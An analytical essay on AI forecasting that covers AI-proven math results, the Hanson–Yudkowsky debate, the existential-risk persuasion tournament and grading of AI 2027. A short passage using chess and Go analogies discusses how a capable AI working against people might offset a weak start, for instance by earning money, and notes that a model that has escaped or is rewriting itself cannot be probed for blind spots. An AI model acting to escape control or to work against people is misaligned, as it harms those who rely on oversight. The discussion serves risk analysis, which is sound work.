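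In mathematics, a machine's discovery can surprise people even if they know exactly what it was working on. Two results from late 2026 contradicted what many experts believed.

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps. Over several decades, researchers brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's AI system proved the minimum is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices would take 100 million steps with an exponent of 2 and a billion with an exponent of 9/4.

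Nobody had proved that a matrix multiplication exponent of 2 was impossible or found a method that came near it. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) traced researchers' opinions about whether it could be reached to "a sense of how the world should be".

The other result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least cⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than 1. An OpenAI model found an algorithm that, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. The exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n as n grows, so the number of steps eventually falls below cⁿ for any such c. But the fraction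 shrinks very slowly. It is about 27 percent with a million variables, and halving it would take 10²⁴ variables.

The hypothesis had better support than the guess about matrices. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called it reasonable because more than fifty years of effort had barely improved on brute force. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose we start with a 50 percent probability that a faster method exists. If people would have had a 60 percent chance of finding it in fifty years if it existed, their failure should lower our probability to 29 percent. If they would have had only a 10 percent chance, our probability should fall only to 47 percent. Forecasters make the same inference when they list a task as something AI can't do because no person has managed it.

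We can't correct for this by expecting AI to find that every problem is easier than experts thought. Multiplying matrices turned out to be harder than many had hoped, and 3-SAT turned out to be easier. Someone in 2025 could reasonably have predicted that AI would settle how hard both problems are, but this would not have helped them predict the answers.

Both surprises were about mathematical facts, not the machine's choices. The exponent would have been 9/4 whoever proved it, so people's failure to predict it doesn't show that the proof was beyond them. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Outsiders have also re-proved OpenAI's faster method for matrices. Finding a simpler proof takes real understanding, but it is much easier once you know that the statement is true and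 have one proof to work from.

With a proof checker, people can know that a result is true well before they understand why. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the theoretical computer scientist Yuen describes an AI proof that begins where his own work had stopped. He presumes the proof is correct, because there is reportedly a version for the proof checker Lean, but he expects to need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition at the key point, though he thought specialists in other areas probably knew the techniques between them. So far, experts have been able to work on understanding such results afterwards.

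### What carries over to the open world

Leela plays to win, so the chess results are evidence about what happens once a capable system is working against people, but not about whether a capable system would work against people in the first place.

If there were such a contest, the time people had to think might matter more than their starting advantage. In Kaufman's estimates for slow chess, a human gains about 200 rating points when the engine starts without a rook instead of without a knight, while the difference between three minutes and ninety minutes was worth almost 600. Reviewing an AI's proposal for a month before acting on it is like slow chess, whereas defending a computer network against an automated attack is closer to blitz, with the attacker choosing the speed.

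Chess also fixes each side's resources. Leela can't make up for a missing rook with resources from outside the game, but a system in the open world might be able to make up for a weak start, for example by earning money. Leela's human opponents also can't consult another program, change the rules or walk away without losing. With a strong program's help, almost anyone could beat Leela if they started a queen ahead. How much a superintelligence could do from a weak position would therefore depend on whether people had other AI systems that were nearly as capable and that they could trust.

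The attacks on KataGo suggest that such a system could have blind spots, but finding them took many games against an unchanging copy. Developers can run this kind of search on a model they hold on their own computers, but not on one that has escaped or is rewriting itself. Blind spots also endanger people who rely on a system. A hospital or power company that adopted an AI for its excellent average results could still encounter a situation that the AI handles worse than a beginner would.

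Mathematicians can check a proof before anyone uses it. Few plans in business, medicine or politics can be checked that way, and often the only full test is to carry them out. An official deciding whether to approve a strange proposal from a system with a good record faces the same problem as the commentators who saw AlphaGo's move 37, except that the official has to decide before seeing the result, while the commentators could wait for the end of the game.

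## How earlier forecasts have fared

Since 2022, most people who forecast AI's abilities have underestimated them. Most people who predicted that AI would barely change the economy by now have been right. Hardly any forecasts about whether humans can control AI can be checked yet, so nobody has a track record on that question.

### Vinge's thirty years

In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. AI enthusiasts often promised things "in thirty years" without giving specific dates, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

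The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. By then, programs were far better than people at chess and Go. GPT-4 could write essays and working code but made elementary mistakes. No system greatly exceeded the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and none does in December 2026, although AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

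Whether Vinge was wrong depends on what he meant by "means". Nobody in 2023 knew how to build a superintelligence, but if a company builds one in 2029 by scaling up the methods and chips of 2023, his defenders can say that the means existed in 2023. The 2030 limit is easier to check, and it hasn't passed yet. His claim about the end of the human era can't be tested until someone builds a superintelligence.

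### Who was right in 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly debated whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it outgrew everyone else. That question is still open, but we can now judge several smaller disagreements from the debate and the follow-ups they wrote up to 2013.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was right |
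| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky looks right |
| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread easily? | Yes | Probably not | Hanson was mostly right |
| Does AI need huge computing power? | It matters a great deal | A 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | Hanson was much closer |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes | Much less, with the right design | Mixed |
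| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Mostly from many small ones | Yes, perhaps ten or fewer | Disputed |

Computing power is probably the most important row. Modern AI took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than before. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. That would have astonished anyone who thought a good programmer could manage with a desktop. Hanson's earlier claim that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously" fairly describes what happened.

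Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw that developers would train one general-purpose network on a large share of everything people have written, and that it would learn to translate, program and argue as a result. Hanson expected much of an AI's knowledge to come from databases like Cyc, where people enter facts by hand, and Yudkowsky had dismissed the hardware that such training needed.

Supporters of Hanson and Yudkowsky judge the debate differently. Hanson's supporters give most weight to computing power and to the spread of shared designs, since nearly all leading language models now use the same basic architecture, the transformer. Yudkowsky's supporters think he can correct his mistakes without giving up his main argument. They point to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without any human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow programs to do that, and language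 models do depend on human writing.

Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3 showed he was right, because a simple design worked across many subjects. A clear prediction of this is hard to find in what he wrote at the time. He did say that human-level AI would be good at many things, but that isn't a claim about how simple its design would be.

The debate and its follow-ups fill about 700 pages, but the two men would have agreed on how to check very few of the claims in them. Hanson's rule of relying on concepts that had already proved useful for prediction worked well for forecasting the convergence of designs, a familiar pattern in young industries. It helped much less with Cyc and brain copying, where the question was whether a particular technology would work.

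### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on existential risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, including 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Participants gave probabilities, argued about them and revised them, with incentives both to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

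By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
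| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores at once, so each group's misses are better counted as one large mistake. The superforecasters' mistake was larger. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts' figures. The Olympiad result also counts in Yudkowsky's favor against Paul Christiano, because an early gold medal was one of the few things they had clearly disagreed about in 2021.

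Across questions in the experts' own fields, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect fast progress in whatever technology they know best, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

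Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple rules. Even so, this is decent evidence for extrapolating trends over two or three years rather than trusting one person's judgment.

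The tournament's long-range forecasts can't be scored yet, but they mostly gave dramatic outcomes a low probability. The median superforecaster put the chance of world output growing by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100 at only a few percent. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

### Newer forecasts, still too low

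The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

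The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, so the median expert's estimates imply a roughly 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050, rather than 50 percent.

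The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far and ended up close to the experts.

The median expert in the survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model could already do so on tasks that take 3.1 hours.

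Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated progress. The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

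Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it would partly return to the old pace. He had also misread low test scores. If a model's score doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the equivalent step from 10 percent is to 20, but he had been expecting about 12.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. A forecaster in early 2025 who knew how good AI would be at mathematics by late 2026 might well have predicted more disruption than we have seen. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that impact can trail far behind capability, although a forecast of no large change within two years is likely to be right about almost anything.

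### Two dates from one survey

In 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2060. When they repeated the survey in 2023, the median was 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that this date moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, while the median for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

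The 69-year gap between the forecasts for when machines could do every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) is much harder to explain than either change. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, and the two dates ought to be nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues interpret the gap as the decades companies would need to adopt the machines. But the labor question asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone used them.

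According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, different respondents answered the questions about "tasks" and "occupations", so none of them could notice that the answers conflicted. Someone asked about tasks may think of exam problems, while someone asked about occupations may think of surgeons and plumbers. Respondents probably didn't have a settled date in mind and worked one out from the question's wording.

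The thirteen-year change probably reflects a real shift in opinion, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and both medians moved earlier. But it is hard to interpret, because the choice of question made five times as much difference as a year of rapid progress did. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations moved than of when the events they forecast will happen.

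### AI 2027 and its grades

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story with dates and numbers. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. They drew on trends, war games, expert comments and experience of working at OpenAI. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same beginning.

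In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, which is easy to mistake for the year by which it thought this more likely than not. If a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 12 percent to 2029, 8 percent to 2030 and the rest to later years or never, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030. The group added a note about this distinction in November 2025.

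The AI Futures Project compared the pace of its own scenario, AI 2027, with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). A measure that takes nine months to rise as far as it does in six months of the scenario is moving at 67 percent of the scenario's pace. The report put the overall pace at about 65 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, were far behind. The scenario had them rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5 percent. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated scores on this test, so not every forecast of capability has been too low.

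The overall figure depends on choices the graders made. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally would have raised the average to 75 percent. The graders averaged by category instead, which gave their own predictions a lower score. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent, but it dropped older predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores, which had gone badly. This may account for some of the improvement.

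Outside reviewers have mostly judged the story favorably. In 2025, forecasters at FutureSearch studied the group's models and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive than the group predicted. One of them now writes that many of the story's specific predictions seem "scarily close to our reality" (FutureSearch, 2026). Todd counts the story among the most accurate forecasts he checked.

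Its political predictions did worse. In the story, China has brought together its AI companies and their computing power by mid-2026, which didn't happen. The group also overestimated how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least by the survey they had chosen to measure it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they thought the lead was two months at most.

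Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, AI agents, and roughly how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks. He has since said that the surge was smaller than he expected, and Nardo notes that the split didn't happen. Nardo argues that forecasters can predict capabilities by extending long, smooth trends, but have no such trends for predicting what a government will do. Two stories by overlapping authors are a small sample, but the explanation is convincing.

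By November, AI progress had outpaced the group's own model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put it five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

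So the original story looks more accurate than it did in February, and the model built to improve on it looks less accurate. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, because it relies on METR's estimate, which had a wide margin of error.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that forecasters as a group moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Everyone in it who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were reacting to the same few model releases, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

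### What a good short record is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants had been so far on short-term questions and how likely they thought the various catastrophes were by 2100. If the most accurate participants had agreed about the long term, we could have given their long-term views more weight.

Thirty-eight questions, many with "no change" as the answer, may be too few to tell skilled participants from lucky ones, so the result doesn't show that skill is useless over long periods. More answers will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

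Forecasts of rare disasters are especially slow to test. Suppose one person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year and another thinks it is 5 percent. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 98 percent by the first estimate and 81 percent by the second. After four such years, someone who began evenly divided between the two estimates should be only 55 percent confident in the first, even though the estimates differ tenfold.

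Someone who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics is a better guide to next year's models than someone who missed it. But forecasting wages or human control in 2050 also requires predicting how firms, voters and governments will respond, and even the most successful forecasters of capability have been poor at this.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about AI can also alter the outcome, which a weather forecast can't do. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 60 percent if governments do nothing and 20 percent if they act, and that the chance they act equals whatever probability a respected forecaster publishes, p. The real chance of disaster is then

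0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.6 − 0.4p

If the forecaster publishes 60 percent, the real chance falls to 36 percent. Only a forecast of 43 percent stays correct after publication. So a forecaster whose warning works will look like an alarmist afterwards. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely, which Fisher and Severini fear will happen if governments and companies that expect powerful AI soon race to build it first.

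Lifland and colleagues clearly hope their forecast will prevent what it describes. They say that if AI researchers of this kind are coming in 2027, the industry should pause or slow down substantially, and governments should then reach an international agreement. Since August, their group's forecasts have therefore been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier published notes implied that they had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of them had assumed there would be none.

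The condition makes the forecast clearer but harder to score. If governments pause AI development early in 2027 and no such researchers appear, the group's forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend going further by asking for separate forecasts under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether a given policy would lower that chance. At least one of the forecasts can then be checked, whichever policy governments choose.
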